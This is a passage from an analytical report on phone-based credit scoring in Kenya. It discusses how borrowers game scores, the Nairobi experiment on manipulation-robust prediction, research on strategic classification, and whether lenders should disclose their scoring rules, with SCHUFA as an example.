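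Other evidence does point to less harassment. The Data Protection Commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, told lenders at a training session in Nairobi that complaints against financial firms had dropped sharply since licensing began, according to Financial Fortune Media. The same report quotes a speaker who claimed that harassment had fallen by over 74% and that debt shaming was "nearly eradicated". The speaker described working with the Commissioner's office but seems to have come from the lenders' side, and the report does not explain what the 74% measures.

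The published figures do not show what share of cases concerned debt shaming or scores. Business Daily lists four types of complaint for 2024: improper handling of consent, unsolicited messages, harassment of third parties and aggressive debt collection. The last three are about how lenders contact people. The first could include data collected for scoring, but the article's examples all concern messages and calls. The fines against Ceres Tech, Mulla Pride and Soko Lending were for the same kind of conduct. The 2022 regulations ban shaming borrowers and using their phone books to message people about unpaid loans, but they do not forbid a lender to read the phone book to compute a score.

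This emphasis is partly right. A lender that tells someone's employer and relatives about a debt does more harm than one that refuses a loan of KES 5,000, and regulators with limited staff should deal with such disclosures first. Oundo concludes that the ODPC lacks the capacity to enforce the existing rules effectively, which makes setting priorities more important.

But the lack of complaints about scores is poor evidence that people are content with them. Someone whose aunt receives a threatening text knows what happened and who did it, and can show the regulator the message. A borrower refused a loan because of a battery reading has no such evidence and may suspect a typing error. The ODPC named failure to explain an automated decision as a ground for complaint only in July 2026, so few such cases could have reached a decision yet.

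Better records would help show whether the silence means anything. Kevin Mutiso, the chair of the lenders' association, told Business Daily in 2025 that the association was preparing a complaints portal, visible to both regulators and lenders, for launch by June 2026. If the portal had a separate category for refusals and low limits, and lenders mentioned it in their refusal texts, the complaints in that category would give regulators their first real measure of how many people object to their scores.

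## How borrowers change their behavior to raise their scores

Borrowers who have no good way to challenge a score can still try to raise it. Those who have heard that regular savers get bigger loans may leave money in a mobile wallet, and those who suspect that the lender looks at the phone itself may keep it charged. Lenders have reason to worry about some of these efforts and to welcome others, and some have no effect.

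### Gaming, improvement, fraud and mistaken theories

Gaming means changing a measured behavior to get a better score without becoming more likely to repay. Improvement raises both the score and the likelihood of repayment. In both cases the lender's records are accurate, because the recorded behavior really happened. Fraud means deceiving the lender, for example by applying under another person's name or by borrowing with no intention of repaying. Borrowers can also misunderstand how the score works and change something that the model ignores or that lowers their score.

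Suppose the vegetable seller buys a power bank and raises the phone's average battery level from 45% to 85%. On the invented scorecard this adds 40 points, enough to get the loan. If nothing else changes, the seller has gamed the score. But with the phone on all day, the seller also misses fewer calls from customers, and if the stall sells more as a result, the purchase is partly an improvement. If the lender's model doesn't use battery level, the seller bought the power bank because of a mistaken belief about the score. The seller doesn't know what is in the model and the lender doesn't know why the battery is full, so neither can tell which of these has happened.

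People can game an incidental signal such as battery level, but it would be odd to call this deceptive. The seller's power bank gives the lender no false belief about the seller's income or debts, because the lender claimed only that full batteries go together with repayment.

Money passing through a mobile wallet is different, because a lender takes it as evidence of business. The seller's sister could send KES 600 every morning and get it back every evening. Ten more days of this would add the missing 40 points without raising the household's income. This is gaming the score, and it comes close to fraud if the seller knows that the lender will mistake the transfers for sales.

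Now suppose the seller asks customers to pay by M-Pesa instead of in cash. The score rises by as much, and the seller is no more likely to repay, so by the definition this is gaming too. But the seller was earning the money all along, and the old score was too low. It seems wrong to object to a change that makes the score more accurate. If the seller also keeps some of the money in the wallet as savings, that is a real improvement, because the money is there when the loan is due.

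Lenders want borrowers to repay small loans early in the hope of getting larger ones. Paying a few days early doesn't make anyone better able to repay a loan ten times the size, but a borrower who wants to keep a high limit has more to lose by defaulting, so this is probably an improvement if the money comes from earnings. The money may also come from another lender. If a borrower owes KES 5,500 and borrows that sum elsewhere at the same 10% fee, the first lender records an early repayment and the borrower now owes KES 6,050. The borrower's score rises even though they have become less likely to repay. Someone who repays five small loans in order to disappear with the sixth is committing fraud, but until then the lender's records look just like those of a good customer.

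### How far people move

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, model gaming as a trade-off between reward and trouble, and they tested the model on phone users in Nairobi. In the model, each person has a natural level of every behavior, such as the number of texts they would send in an ordinary week. A rule then pays a reward β for each extra unit, or takes money off if β is negative. Moving away from the natural level costs effort or money, and the model assumes that this cost grows with the square of the change, d:

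gain = β × d − ½ × c × d²

Here c measures how hard the behavior is to change. The gain is largest when

d = β ÷ c

so a person changes each behavior by its reward divided by its cost.

One rule in the experiment estimated people's incomes and paid them accordingly. Each text sent reduced the payment by 0.395 cents. Giving up the first text costs a person about 0.035 cents in inconvenience, and each further text costs 0.035 cents more than the one before. The eleventh costs about 0.385 cents, slightly less than the 0.395 cents saved, but the twelfth would cost 0.42, so the model predicts that people will send about 11 fewer texts a week. The reward for each outgoing call was larger, at 0.625 cents, but the inconvenience rises by 0.480 cents with each extra call, so the model predicts only about 1.3 more calls.

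Gaming does harm mainly because some people find it easier than others. If everyone found it equally easy, a rule like this one would lead each person to send 11 fewer texts, all payments would rise by the same amount, and the ranking of people would not change. But someone who finds it twice as easy sends 22 fewer, and the resulting gap between two otherwise identical people reflects only their difference in skill at gaming.

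A strategy-robust rule is one that the designer trains to allow for this. The standard method chooses the weights that best predict an outcome from behavior recorded before anybody had a reason to change it. The robust method chooses the weights that best predict the outcome from the behavior the model expects once people have responded to those same weights. In symbols, it keeps the square of this error as small as possible on average:

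error = y − α − β × (x + γ × β ÷ c)

Here, y is the outcome, α is the fixed part of the payment, x is the person's natural behavior, and γ is the person's ability to game, which is 1 for a typical person. The weight β appears twice because a larger weight makes more use of a behavior and gives people more reason to change it. The table compares the two rules for income and shows the changes the model predicts for a typical person.

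| Behavior | Cost of changing it | Standard rule, cents per unit | Predicted weekly change | Robust rule, cents per unit | Predicted weekly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | 11.3 fewer | −0.107 | 3.1 fewer |
| Texts received | 0.037 | +0.065 | 1.8 more | not used | none |
| Texts sent or received, 6 to 10 p.m. | 0.057 | not used | none | −0.121 | 2.1 fewer |
| Calls made | 0.480 | +0.625 | 1.3 more | +0.542 | 1.1 more |

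The robust rule cuts the weight on texts sent, which people can easily change, to about a quarter of what it was, but keeps nearly all the weight on calls, which are harder to change.

A lender might prefer to refit a rule on new data after people have gamed it, but whether that works depends on how they respond to the refitted rule. Björkegren and colleagues ran a simulation designed to make gaming matter a great deal. The standard rule's average squared error rose from 0.25 to about 4,200 once people responded. Refitting lowered it to about 1,500, the next refit returned it to about 4,200, and the rule was still swinging back and forth after a thousand rounds. The robust rule had an error of 6.9. Refitting on the records of all past rounds together did almost as well, at 7.2, so a lender that keeps its old data can avoid the largest errors. In a simulation using the costs of gaming they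 had measured in Kenya, refitting nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse.

The model assumes that the behaviors have no effect on the outcome, so every response to a rule counts as gaming rather than improvement. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, mention the option of using only features that influence the outcome, so that responding to the rule can improve it, as when an exam leads students to study and learn. They note that this restriction can make predictions less accurate. A lender following it would keep savings in the model and probably drop battery data.

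### What changes when there is a cut-off

The rules in the experiment paid a little more for every extra call. A lender usually has a cut-off instead. If it is 600, a borrower at 599 needs one more point to get the loan, while one more point makes no difference to a borrower at 520. *Strategic Classification*, a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters, analyzes this kind of decision as a game. The designer first sets a rule for accepting or rejecting people, taking into account how they will respond. Each person then sees the rule and changes their features if being accepted is worth more to them than the change costs. The paper proves that finding a nearly optimal rule is generally too hard for any known algorithm to do quickly, but it gives a fast method for certain kinds of costs. Björkegren and colleagues' linear rules with squared costs belong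 to one of these kinds.

The seller is 40 points short. Taking the Kenyan cost estimates at face value, 20 more outgoing calls a week would cause about 96 cents' worth of trouble, and 14 fewer calls with unknown numbers about $1.89. Because the cost grows with the square of the change, it is cheaper to do some of each. Thirteen more calls and five fewer unknown callers bring the seller to 601, at a cost of

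½ × 0.480 × 13² + ½ × 1.93 × 5² ≈ 65 cents a week

If the lender averages over a month, the total is about $2.60 for a loan worth roughly $40. This figure is extrapolated from participants who were responding to small weekly rewards, and it ignores customers the seller might lose. Still, it suggests that someone who knew the scorecard and was this close to the cut-off would have good reason to game it.

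With a cut-off of 600, the average applicant, at 603, would do nothing, and so would a person at 400, who is too far below it. Applicants just below 600 would have the most reason to raise their scores, so the lender should find unusually many applicants just above 600 and unusually few just below. It can check its own records for this pattern. The lender could respond by raising the cut-off to 640. Then an applicant who scored 603 without trying would need 37 more points, and people who can't or won't game the score would lose loans they used to get.

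### The experiment in Nairobi

Björkegren and colleagues worked with the Busara Center, a research organization in Nairobi, and built an app called Smart Sensing that imitated a digital lender's. In the plan they filed with the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economic experiments, they aimed to recruit about 1,200 people. A larger budget let them recruit 1,557, all adults with smartphones. The app ran in the background and turned data on calls, texts, app use, location, wifi connections and battery level (recorded every 15 minutes) into more than 1,000 features.

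Each Wednesday the app offered participants a new "challenge" that ran until the following Tuesday, and the researchers paid them by mobile money the next day. For the first 19 weeks, the researchers randomly assigned people either to weeks with no incentive or to simple rules that paid for one behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. This let them measure each person's natural behavior and how much people would change it for a given reward.

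People responded to the simple rules. Each extra cent of reward per text was associated with about 25 more texts a week, and each extra cent per person called during working hours was associated with calling an average of half a person more. The estimate for texts is imprecise (its standard error is 16), but taking all the behaviors together, the researchers could reject the hypothesis that rewards had no effect. Paying people for missed incoming calls also led them to send more texts, perhaps to ask their friends to call.

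Outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming about twice as easy as those at the 10th. People who described their technical skills as advanced found it only 9% easier on average, so most of the variation came from something the survey did not capture.

Average battery level was one of the features that best predicted income or intelligence, and it was also easy to change. A lender would prefer a predictive feature to be hard to change. But the best single feature explained only about 1.5% of the differences between people. Income and intelligence are also not the same as repayment, so the result does not show that battery level predicts default.

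In the last eight weeks, the researchers used complete rules like those a lender might use. The app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they had a particular characteristic. The eight characteristics included being a high earner, being intelligent, and being married. The researchers randomized whether the rule behind the guess was standard or strategy-robust and whether the participant could see it. Participants in the hidden condition learned only the characteristic and the possible reward. Those in the disclosed condition also got the formula in words, such as 5 shillings for every 10 calls, and sliders that calculated what they would earn.

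The researchers measured a rule's error in dollars. They took the difference between what the rule paid each person and what it should have paid given the person's true characteristic, squared the differences, averaged them, and took the square root.

| Average error | Standard rule, all characteristics | Robust rule, all characteristics | Standard rule, income only | Robust rule, income only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
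| In weeks without incentives | $3.66 | $3.74 | $3.57 | $3.58 |
| Hidden rule | $3.78 | $3.71 | $3.55 | $3.53 |
| Disclosed rule, as the model predicted | $7.78 | $4.02 | $3.70 | $3.59 |
| Disclosed rule, as it turned out | $4.64 | $4.13 | $3.68 | $3.48 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. For an organization that now uses a standard rule in secret, the relevant comparison is between that rule and a disclosed robust one, which had an error of $4.13, only 9.3% higher. The disclosed robust rule's error was about 11% higher than the hidden robust rule's, which was $3.71.

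The robust rule's advantage under disclosure is statistically significant when the researchers combine all the characteristics (p = 0.021), but not for income alone (p = 0.495), where each rule had fewer than 100 weekly observations. The model predicted the robust rule's performance well but greatly overestimated how much gaming would hurt the standard rules.

The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) supports these figures in part. It reports the same prediction errors of $3.78, $4.64 and $4.13, along with a check that excludes anyone the researchers had earlier paid to change one of the behaviors in the rule. In this smaller group, the robust rule still did better than the standard one under disclosure, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68. But the hidden standard rule did worse than either, at $5.12, so disclosure did not appear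 to increase error. The $5.12 figure has a wide margin of error. The experiment still seems to support the robust rule more firmly than it supports any particular estimate of how much disclosure increases error.

In earlier drafts, too, the cost of disclosure was lower with a robust rule than with the standard rule. With the robust rule, it was about 8% in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) and 6% in the 2023 version. With the standard rule, it went from 23% to 17% and back to 23%. The data came from the same experiment, so the differences between versions must come from choices in the analysis.

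The choice of characteristics probably also made the robust method look better. The researchers had registered a plan to pick characteristics that phone use predicted well and that they could explain to participants. During the experiment, they added a requirement that the two methods produce sufficiently different rules. They acknowledge that this tends to favor characteristics whose rules are easy to game, which is where a robust method helps most.

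### Features that are hard to game

A lender may be able to deal with gaming without a model of behavior, by leaving out the features that people change most easily. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this for income by limiting the standard method to the half of the features that were hardest to change. They predicted an error of $3.60 under disclosure, against $3.88 for the unrestricted standard rule and $3.59 for their robust rule. For intelligence, all three errors were within two cents of each other. They prefer the robust rule, which can still get some information from a feature that people game. But a lender that dropped battery level because it is easy to change might lose very little accuracy.

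Choosing the features by intuition would be harder. The researchers asked 171 people, 13 of them experts in relevant fields, to predict how far Kenyans would change various phone habits for money. The costs of changing each habit implied by these predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Respondents generally expected people to change their habits more than they did. One wrote that anyone paid by the second for calls would phone a friend and leave the line open all day.

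Making a rule hard to game also conflicts with making it legible. The number of texts a person sends was the easiest feature to change, with a cost of 0.03, while the day-to-day variation in that number had a cost of 92. The two costs are in different units, so their ratio means little, but people generally found complex behaviors harder to change than simple ones. A lender that looked only for features that are hard to game would end up with ones like the day-to-day variation in texts, and a refused borrower could do very little with that explanation.

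### What people did when the rule was hidden

When participants could see the rules, about 75% of the estimated changes in behavior went in the direction the rules rewarded, compared with 38.5% when they could not. Random guessing should have produced about 50%.

The income rule may show what went wrong. It paid participants more for making calls and receiving texts, and less for sending texts. Participants who didn't know this sent about 12 more texts a week than in weeks without incentives, received 17 more and made about five fewer calls. Those who did know sent about 17 fewer texts and made about 14 more calls. None of these estimates is precise enough to be conclusive on its own, but someone trying to look like a high earner might send more texts because they picture rich people as busy.

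Mistaken theories are a likely explanation for the pattern across all the rules, but people may also use their phones differently around Christmas. The researchers compared behavior under the complete rules, in November, December and January, with behavior in the incentive-free weeks, which mostly came earlier. A seasonal change would shift behavior in the disclosed group too, but that group's incentives were clear enough to outweigh it.

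If mistaken theories are the explanation, they hurt borrowers more than lenders. The participants risked some airtime for a small reward, but a market trader who believes that lenders count calls may spend money every week on a habit that lowers the score. Borrowers in India, such as the woman who applied on her husband's phone, already had theories about how the score worked but could not check them.

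### From rewards to loans

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid cash. The average weekly payment was close in size to a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, about $4.80, but participants didn't have to repay it and very little of it depended on gaming. Under the standard income rule, the fixed part of the payment was $3.01. A typical person who responded exactly as the model predicts would have earned about five cents more, and the effort involved would have offset half of that gain. Given such a small incentive, the lack of a significant income result is unsurprising.

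Real borrowers near a cut-off have much stronger reasons to game the score than the experiment's participants did. They also have more time, since they can experiment over months of small loans, while participants had less than a week with each rule. But hardly any borrowers have the formula and a set of sliders, so the disclosed condition is closer to what would happen if lenders published their scorecards than to what happens now.

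The rules were also simpler than most scorecards. The researchers limited each one to three features so that people could read it on a small screen. Spreading the weight over more features gives people less reason to change any one of them and makes the rule harder to learn.

Phone use predicted very little. It explained 2.6% of the differences in income between participants and 2.7% of the differences in intelligence, which the researchers attributed to a small and fairly similar group observed for a short time. Paying everybody the same amount would have given an error of about $3.60 for income, almost as low as the standard rule's $3.57. A 23% increase in the error of such a weak rule is hard to translate into defaults. A lender whose model has an AUC of 0.65 or 0.80 has more accuracy to lose from gaming, but it may also have features that are harder to game, such as repayment history.

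The biggest difference between the experiment and real lending may be who games the score. Suppose a seller would make KES 1,500 on stock bought with a KES 5,000 loan. After the KES 500 fee, the loan is worth KES 1,000 to the seller. To someone who doesn't intend to repay, it is worth nearly KES 5,000, after subtracting the value of the future loans they would lose. That person has reason to spend several times as much on raising a score. Gaming would then bring in the applicants the score is meant to keep out. The experiment could not capture this, because married and single participants were equally interested in the reward for appearing married.

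Reliable people may be better at keeping a phone charged once they know it affects their score, in which case the lender can learn something useful from their effort. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this case and its opposite. When the people the rule was meant to favor found gaming easier, gaming reduced the standard rule's average squared error from 24.6 to 20.5. When they found it harder, the error rose to about 80. Only repayment data could show which case applies to borrowers in Kenya.

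### Borrowers' tactics outside the experiment

There is much less evidence from actual lending, and most of it is anecdotal. The closest thing to a measurement is a 2018 survey in Kenya and Tanzania by the financial-inclusion organization FSD Kenya, which Björkegren and colleagues cite. Qualifying for a larger digital loan was among the five most common reasons people gave for saving in a mobile-money account. So a good number of borrowers had a theory of how the score worked, acted on it, and were open about it. The survey does not show that their limits rose or that they became better risks. It also does not distinguish borrowers who improved by keeping money in the account for months from those who gamed the score by depositing money the day before applying and withdrawing it the day after.

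Björkegren and colleagues quote a 2015 Bloomberg article about a man who studied one lender's approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data, and worked out how its algorithm behaved. He then took $30,000 in a single day and disappeared. The case shows that a determined person can learn a hidden rule by experiment, but he was preparing a fraud, so it doesn't show what ordinary borrowers do with a second SIM card. Many people in Kenya may have one for cheaper calls. Registration also ties each number to an identity, so a defaulter who buys a new card in their own name does not get a clean record with a lender that checks.

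Björkegren and colleagues also wrote in 2020 that manipulation had become "commonplace" as borrowers learned which behaviors raised their limits. They cite the Bloomberg story, one earlier source and the savings survey, which are not enough to show how common manipulation is. In 2023 they wrote that several lenders had restricted lending after experiencing manipulation, but they do not name the lenders. Both claims may well be based on what lenders told them.

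Researchers have measured responses more carefully in programs that hand out public money. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to report 16% fewer of them in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. In Colombia, after the government let local officials see the formula that decided who qualified for a program, manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Both cases support the idea that people respond to rules about money. They are less useful as a guide to phone-based lending, because the Indonesians only had to answer a question differently, while a borrower can't tell an app that the battery was full when it was not.

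Borrowing from one lender to repay another would matter more to lenders than any change in phone habits, since it makes a person look safer as their debts grow. Borrowers do have the opportunity. The first customers of the Nairobi startup Moonshot often owed money to several lenders at once, though they repaid too casually to have been trying to raise their loan limits. To detect this, a lender would need to see messages about a repayment and a new loan from a competitor arrive in the same inbox on the same day. An app that reads M-Pesa messages could easily find such pairs, but a lender that did not look for them would record only another early repayment.

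## Whether disclosure defeats the score

The obvious response for lenders that worry about gaming is to tell borrowers as little as possible. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, used to say officially that it kept its formula secret to prevent manipulation, according to Basic Thinking's *Score Simulator so will die Schufa ihr Image aufpolieren* (2022). In March 2026 it introduced a score that consumers can calculate themselves, according to Fiedler's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (2026). The case for secrecy must therefore be weaker than SCHUFA once thought, or weaker for some scores than for others.

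The lenders' argument goes like this:

1. If people know how a score works, they will game it.
2. Gaming makes the score less accurate.
3. A less accurate score makes loans dearer or leads to more refusals.
4. So lenders should keep their scoring rules secret.

The Nairobi experiment gives the argument some support. Disclosure raised the error of a standard rule by 23%, though the increase was only 9.3% for lenders that switched to a strategy-robust rule at the same time. But the argument leaves out the possibility of disclosing only part of a rule. It also depends on the assumptions that secrecy works, that lenders have no better remedy, and that cheaper loans matter more than anything a refused person loses.

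### How much each level of disclosure gives away

The table shows what the vegetable seller, 40 points short on the invented scorecard, could do with four levels of disclosure.

| What the lender discloses | What the seller learns | What the seller can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Types of data | "Device usage patterns", call records, mobile money | Guess |
| Main reasons for the refusal | Calls with unknown numbers, battery level, outgoing calls | Change the right habits without knowing how far |
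| Amounts for this refusal | −21, −20, −10 and +8 points against the average applicant | Work out roughly what would reach the cut-off |
| All points and the cut-off | The whole scorecard | Find the cheapest route before applying |

Disclosing only the types of data used allows hardly any gaming. In Nairobi, when the rules were hidden, the estimated changes in participants' behavior went in the wrong direction more often than not, though most of the estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive. Participants would not have learned much more from a phrase like "device usage patterns".

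Disclosing the reasons for a score, but not how much each one counts, makes gaming more costly and less certain but doesn't prevent it. A seller who knew only the reasons might rely on a single habit instead of the cheapest mix, which costs about 65 cents' worth of trouble a week. On the same Kenyan estimates, making extra calls or avoiding unknown callers would still cost less than $2 a week, for a loan worth roughly $40.

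More importantly, a notice goes only to someone the lender has already refused, and it covers only that person's weak points. A published scorecard also reaches people who plan to take one loan and never repay it, and they have the most to gain from a high score. The argument for keeping the full set of weights secret is therefore much stronger than the argument for not telling applicants why the lender refused them.

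A lender could also publish only a range for the cut-off, such as 600 to 640. To be sure of a loan, the seller must then gain 80 points instead of 40. The cost of changing a habit grows with the square of the change, so this costs four times as much, about $2.50 a week, and some people will give up. But an applicant with 620 points may spend money to reach 640 even though the real cut-off is 610.

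*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies this kind of disclosure, in which the decision-maker announces a set of possible rules that includes the real one and a regulator limits the size of the set. People change their behavior only if they can pass under every rule in the set. For any given rule, a larger set makes it harder for deserving people to be certain of passing. But vagueness doesn't always help the decision-maker, and a moderate amount works best. Hiding only the cut-off has a limited effect. These results come from theory and simulated behavior. They also assume that people plan for the worst case, whereas a borrower who needs money by five in the morning may take a chance.

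Secrecy is most justified for fraud checks. If the Nairobi startup Moonshot published how many applications from one handset raise suspicion, a gang could stay one below that number, and honest borrowers would gain little. But if the check flagged two sisters who share a phone, Moonshot could still tell them it suspects fraud and let them prove who they are.

### SCHUFA's published weights

SCHUFA fully discloses how its new score is calculated. The score uses twelve criteria in place of about 250 data points, and a person with no payment disruptions gets 264 of 999 points, according to PwC Legal. People can earn those points only by paying their bills, which is what lenders want. Other criteria, such as the age of a person's oldest credit card, take years to change. SCHUFA could therefore publish these weights without giving people much they could use to raise their scores quickly.

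It is too early to know whether the score will stay accurate. In *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, SCHUFA says that around 25% of its former industry-score customers use the new score, and it expects around 50% by the end of 2026.

Complaints to German consumer advice centers between March and May 2026 suggest a different problem. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), from the national consumer federation vzbv, reports that people felt forced to avoid switching providers because a switch could lower their score. Someone who keeps a more expensive phone contract to protect a score loses money, and the lender learns nothing new about them. The federation selected striking cases, so they can't show how common this is. They do show that people can question the criteria once they know them. One consumer asked, in translation, "What does my apartment have to do with my finances?",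 which nobody could have asked if the formula were secret.

Other complainants still could not tell which factors had lowered their scores. A lender that publishes its scorecard may neglect to explain individual results.

### Secret rules and rumor

Keeping a rule secret does not stop people from responding to it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair et al., 2021) cites the large amount of online advice on raising American credit scores, and OpenSCHUFA, a campaign that collected people's data to reverse-engineer the old German credit-scoring formula. People also learn from each other's results. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) uses simulations on a credit dataset to track how applicants' beliefs about a hidden rule change as they observe more decisions.

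Ghalme and colleagues use the term "price of opacity" for the accuracy a decision-maker loses by hiding its rule. They measured it on 20,222 loan records from the American peer-to-peer lender Prosper, using six features such as available credit and the number of credit inquiries. The simulated lender used a rule designed to withstand gaming by people who know it. When applicants knew the rule, it was around 84% accurate, about the same as an ordinary model applied to people who don't game. Accuracy was about nine percentage points lower when each applicant had to infer the rule from a few other people's results, and still about four points lower when each had 4,096 examples.

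The lender had raised its bar because it expected applicants to try to meet it, so creditworthy applicants who guessed the rule wrong fell short. Where people had few examples to learn from, the lender refused roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have accepted if they had known the rule. In one illustration from Prosper's social network, a woman would have qualified without changing anything, but she had mostly seen her contacts refused. She changed the features the lender scored in response, and the lender turned her down.

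These figures are limited evidence about lending because the "right" answers were Prosper's own risk scores, not repayment, and the applicants' behavior was simulated. In Nairobi, where real people responded, the hidden robust rule did better than the disclosed one. The results may differ because the Nairobi rules had no cut-off. They paid a little more for each unit of behavior, so nobody had to clear a raised cut-off without seeing it. A lender does have a cut-off, which makes the Prosper result relevant, but only if the lender has raised it to allow for gaming.

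Hiding a rule that keeps changing can lead to more mistakes than publishing it. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) analyzes people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones, as students may study last year's admission scores. In the worst case, the decision-maker makes several times as many mistakes as it would if it published the rule. The multiple depends on how long people remember old rules and on how many kinds of applicant can make themselves look alike. If each older rule counts 90% as much as the one after it, the multiple can be around ten. A lender that refits its model every month without telling anyone creates the conditions for this worst case, though that doesn't mean it will happen.

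### Why refitting may never settle

Besides secrecy, lenders can counter gaming by dropping features that are easy to change, refitting the model often, or training a strategy-robust rule. Refitting is the usual choice, and a simplified example shows why it can fail.

Suppose a lender scores people only on their outgoing calls, and that without gaming, calls would predict repayment perfectly at 2 points per call. People's weekly calls naturally vary by about 15. Some people find it easier than others to make extra calls, and this adds a further variation that has nothing to do with repayment. When the lender refits on the gamed data, the standard method gives

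new weight = 2 ÷ (1 + (variation from gaming ÷ natural variation)²)

If gaming at 2 points per call adds a variation of 45, the new weight is 2 ÷ (1 + 3²) = 0.2 points. People make a tenth of the effort for a tenth of the reward, so gaming then adds only 4.5. Calls look informative again, and the next refit raises the weight to about 1.83. Gaming increases, the weight falls, and eventually it keeps alternating between about 1.75 and 0.25. Each refit suits the behavior that the previous weight produced, but that behavior changes as soon as the new weight takes effect.

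If gaming adds a variation of only 15, the weight goes from 2 to 1, then 1.6, then 1.22, and settles near 1.36. In this example, refitting settles if gaming at the original weight adds less than twice the natural variation. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of research on predictions that change what they predict, gives a general version of the condition. Repeated refitting is guaranteed to settle if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the rule and the lender's measure of error meets some technical requirements, but it may not settle otherwise.

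*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) found that pooling data from several past rounds reduced the swings in a simulated credit-scoring task, though pooling more rounds could also produce larger errors before the model settled.

In the example with the variation of 45, the alternating weights have errors of about 5.2 and 0.76, on a scale where giving everybody the same score has an error of 1. A strategy-robust rule would use 0.67 points per call from the start and have an error of 0.56. Dropping calls would have an error of 1 here, because the lender has no other information, but it would lose much less accuracy if mobile-money records contained most of the same information. The robust rule requires an estimate of how easily people change each habit. Björkegren and colleagues estimated this from weeks of randomized payments, which a small lender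 may not want to fund. Such a lender would do better to drop the features that are easiest to change than to refit on its latest data every month.

### Who bears the loss

Gaming can still raise defaults after a lender has done what it can to prevent it. If the default rate on loans of KES 5,000 rises from 8% to 10%, the lender's break-even fee rises from about KES 435 to KES 556. Every borrower then pays KES 121 more, including those who never gamed the score, and someone who borrows every month would notice the increase.

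A lender can raise its cut-off instead, which burdens a smaller group. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden of a rule as the average cost that people who deserve acceptance would have to bear to get it. The paper proves that, for a broad class of costs, a decision-maker that guards against gaming can become more accurate only by increasing this burden.

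An illustration of this result uses 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a higher cut-off required more of them to raise their scores by more points. The difference in burden between the groups grew with the cut-off at every assumed cost of raising a score by one point. The scores and repayments are real, but the costs were not measured.

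This result supports secrecy only if nobody learns the rule. In that case nobody games it, and the lender has no need to raise the bar. When the rule leaks to some people, the lender still has a reason to raise the bar, and those who don't know the rule must guess how to clear it.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) shows what happens when one group can change its features more easily than another. Suppose that people who naturally score 600 or more are good risks. To get a loan, salaried workers with electricity at home find it worthwhile to raise their scores by up to 40 points, and market traders by up to 10. A cut-off of 640 would be right for the workers and 610 for the traders, but the lender uses one cut-off for everyone, say 620. It then accepts bad risks among the workers, those who naturally score 580 to 600, and refuses good risks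 among the traders, those who naturally score 600 to 610. Any single cut-off between 610 and 640 leads to at least one of these mistakes.

The lender might give the traders power banks so that they can also add 40 points for the same effort. It can then set the cut-off at 640 and make no mistakes. But traders who naturally score 620 to 640 used to get loans without trying and now have to work for them. If people are evenly spread over these scores, the losses among traders outweigh the gains, and their total benefit from borrowing falls by a fifth. The workers' total falls by half, partly because the bad risks among them no longer get loans. Hu and colleagues prove that a subsidy can help only the decision-maker and leave both groups worse off.

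Borrowers have unequal information about a hidden rule, as well as unequal costs in meeting it. In the simulations, Prosper borrowers with few connections fared worse when the rule was hidden. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related research where groups learn a rule only from people similar to themselves. Traders who know few approved borrowers would learn mostly from refusals. Disclosure removes this disadvantage, but it doesn't lower the price of a power bank for someone without a socket.

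Disclosure may also serve lenders more than borrowers. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Wang and colleagues that publishing an algorithm often benefits the firm but not necessarily the people it evaluates. A lender that wants customers to leave money in its wallet could publish a rule that rewards them for doing so. A regulator should therefore not take a lender's willingness to publish a rule as proof that the rule is good for borrowers.

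### Whether accuracy outweighs reasons

Even if disclosure always reduced accuracy somewhat, lenders would be justified in keeping their rules secret only if the lost accuracy were worth more than giving applicants reasons. One argument that it is worth more is that borrowers themselves might prefer cheaper loans. If a lender offered all its applicants a choice between KES 121 off the fee and an explanation if they were refused, many would probably take the discount.

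But most of those people expect to be accepted. Secrecy gives them a small saving, while the harm falls on the people the lender refuses, some of whom would have repaid. Someone who loses a loan because of a wrong record, and can't find the mistake because the lender wants to deter others from gaming the score, has a strong complaint that the saving to everyone else does not answer.

The complaint supports some kinds of disclosure more than others. To find a mistake or appeal, the seller needs the recorded values and the reasons that counted toward the refusal. The weights of features that played no part in it would add little. In a separate statement on credit scoring, vzbv asks that bureaus disclose how strongly each feature influenced a person's score and in which direction. The claim to reasons extends about that far. This disclosure reveals more to people trying to game the score than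 a list of reasons would, but less than the whole scorecard would.

Examiners can fairly keep their questions secret because candidates know the syllabus and can prepare by learning the subject. A secret lending rule based on income and repayment would be similar, because applicants could prepare by earning and repaying. Lenders can't use this comparison to defend a secret rule based on battery level, because no sensible preparation would lead an applicant to a battery level of 85%.

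### Disclosure to auditors

A lender could show its complete rule to an auditor or regulator but not to the public. Someone competent could then test whether the battery feature predicts anything and whether women get lower scores for no good reason. Competitors would not see the rule, and few people would learn enough to game the score.

An auditor could check facts that applicants can't. For example, only someone with access to the model can tell whether the lender chose the comparison behind its reason notices so that the notices wouldn't mention the battery.

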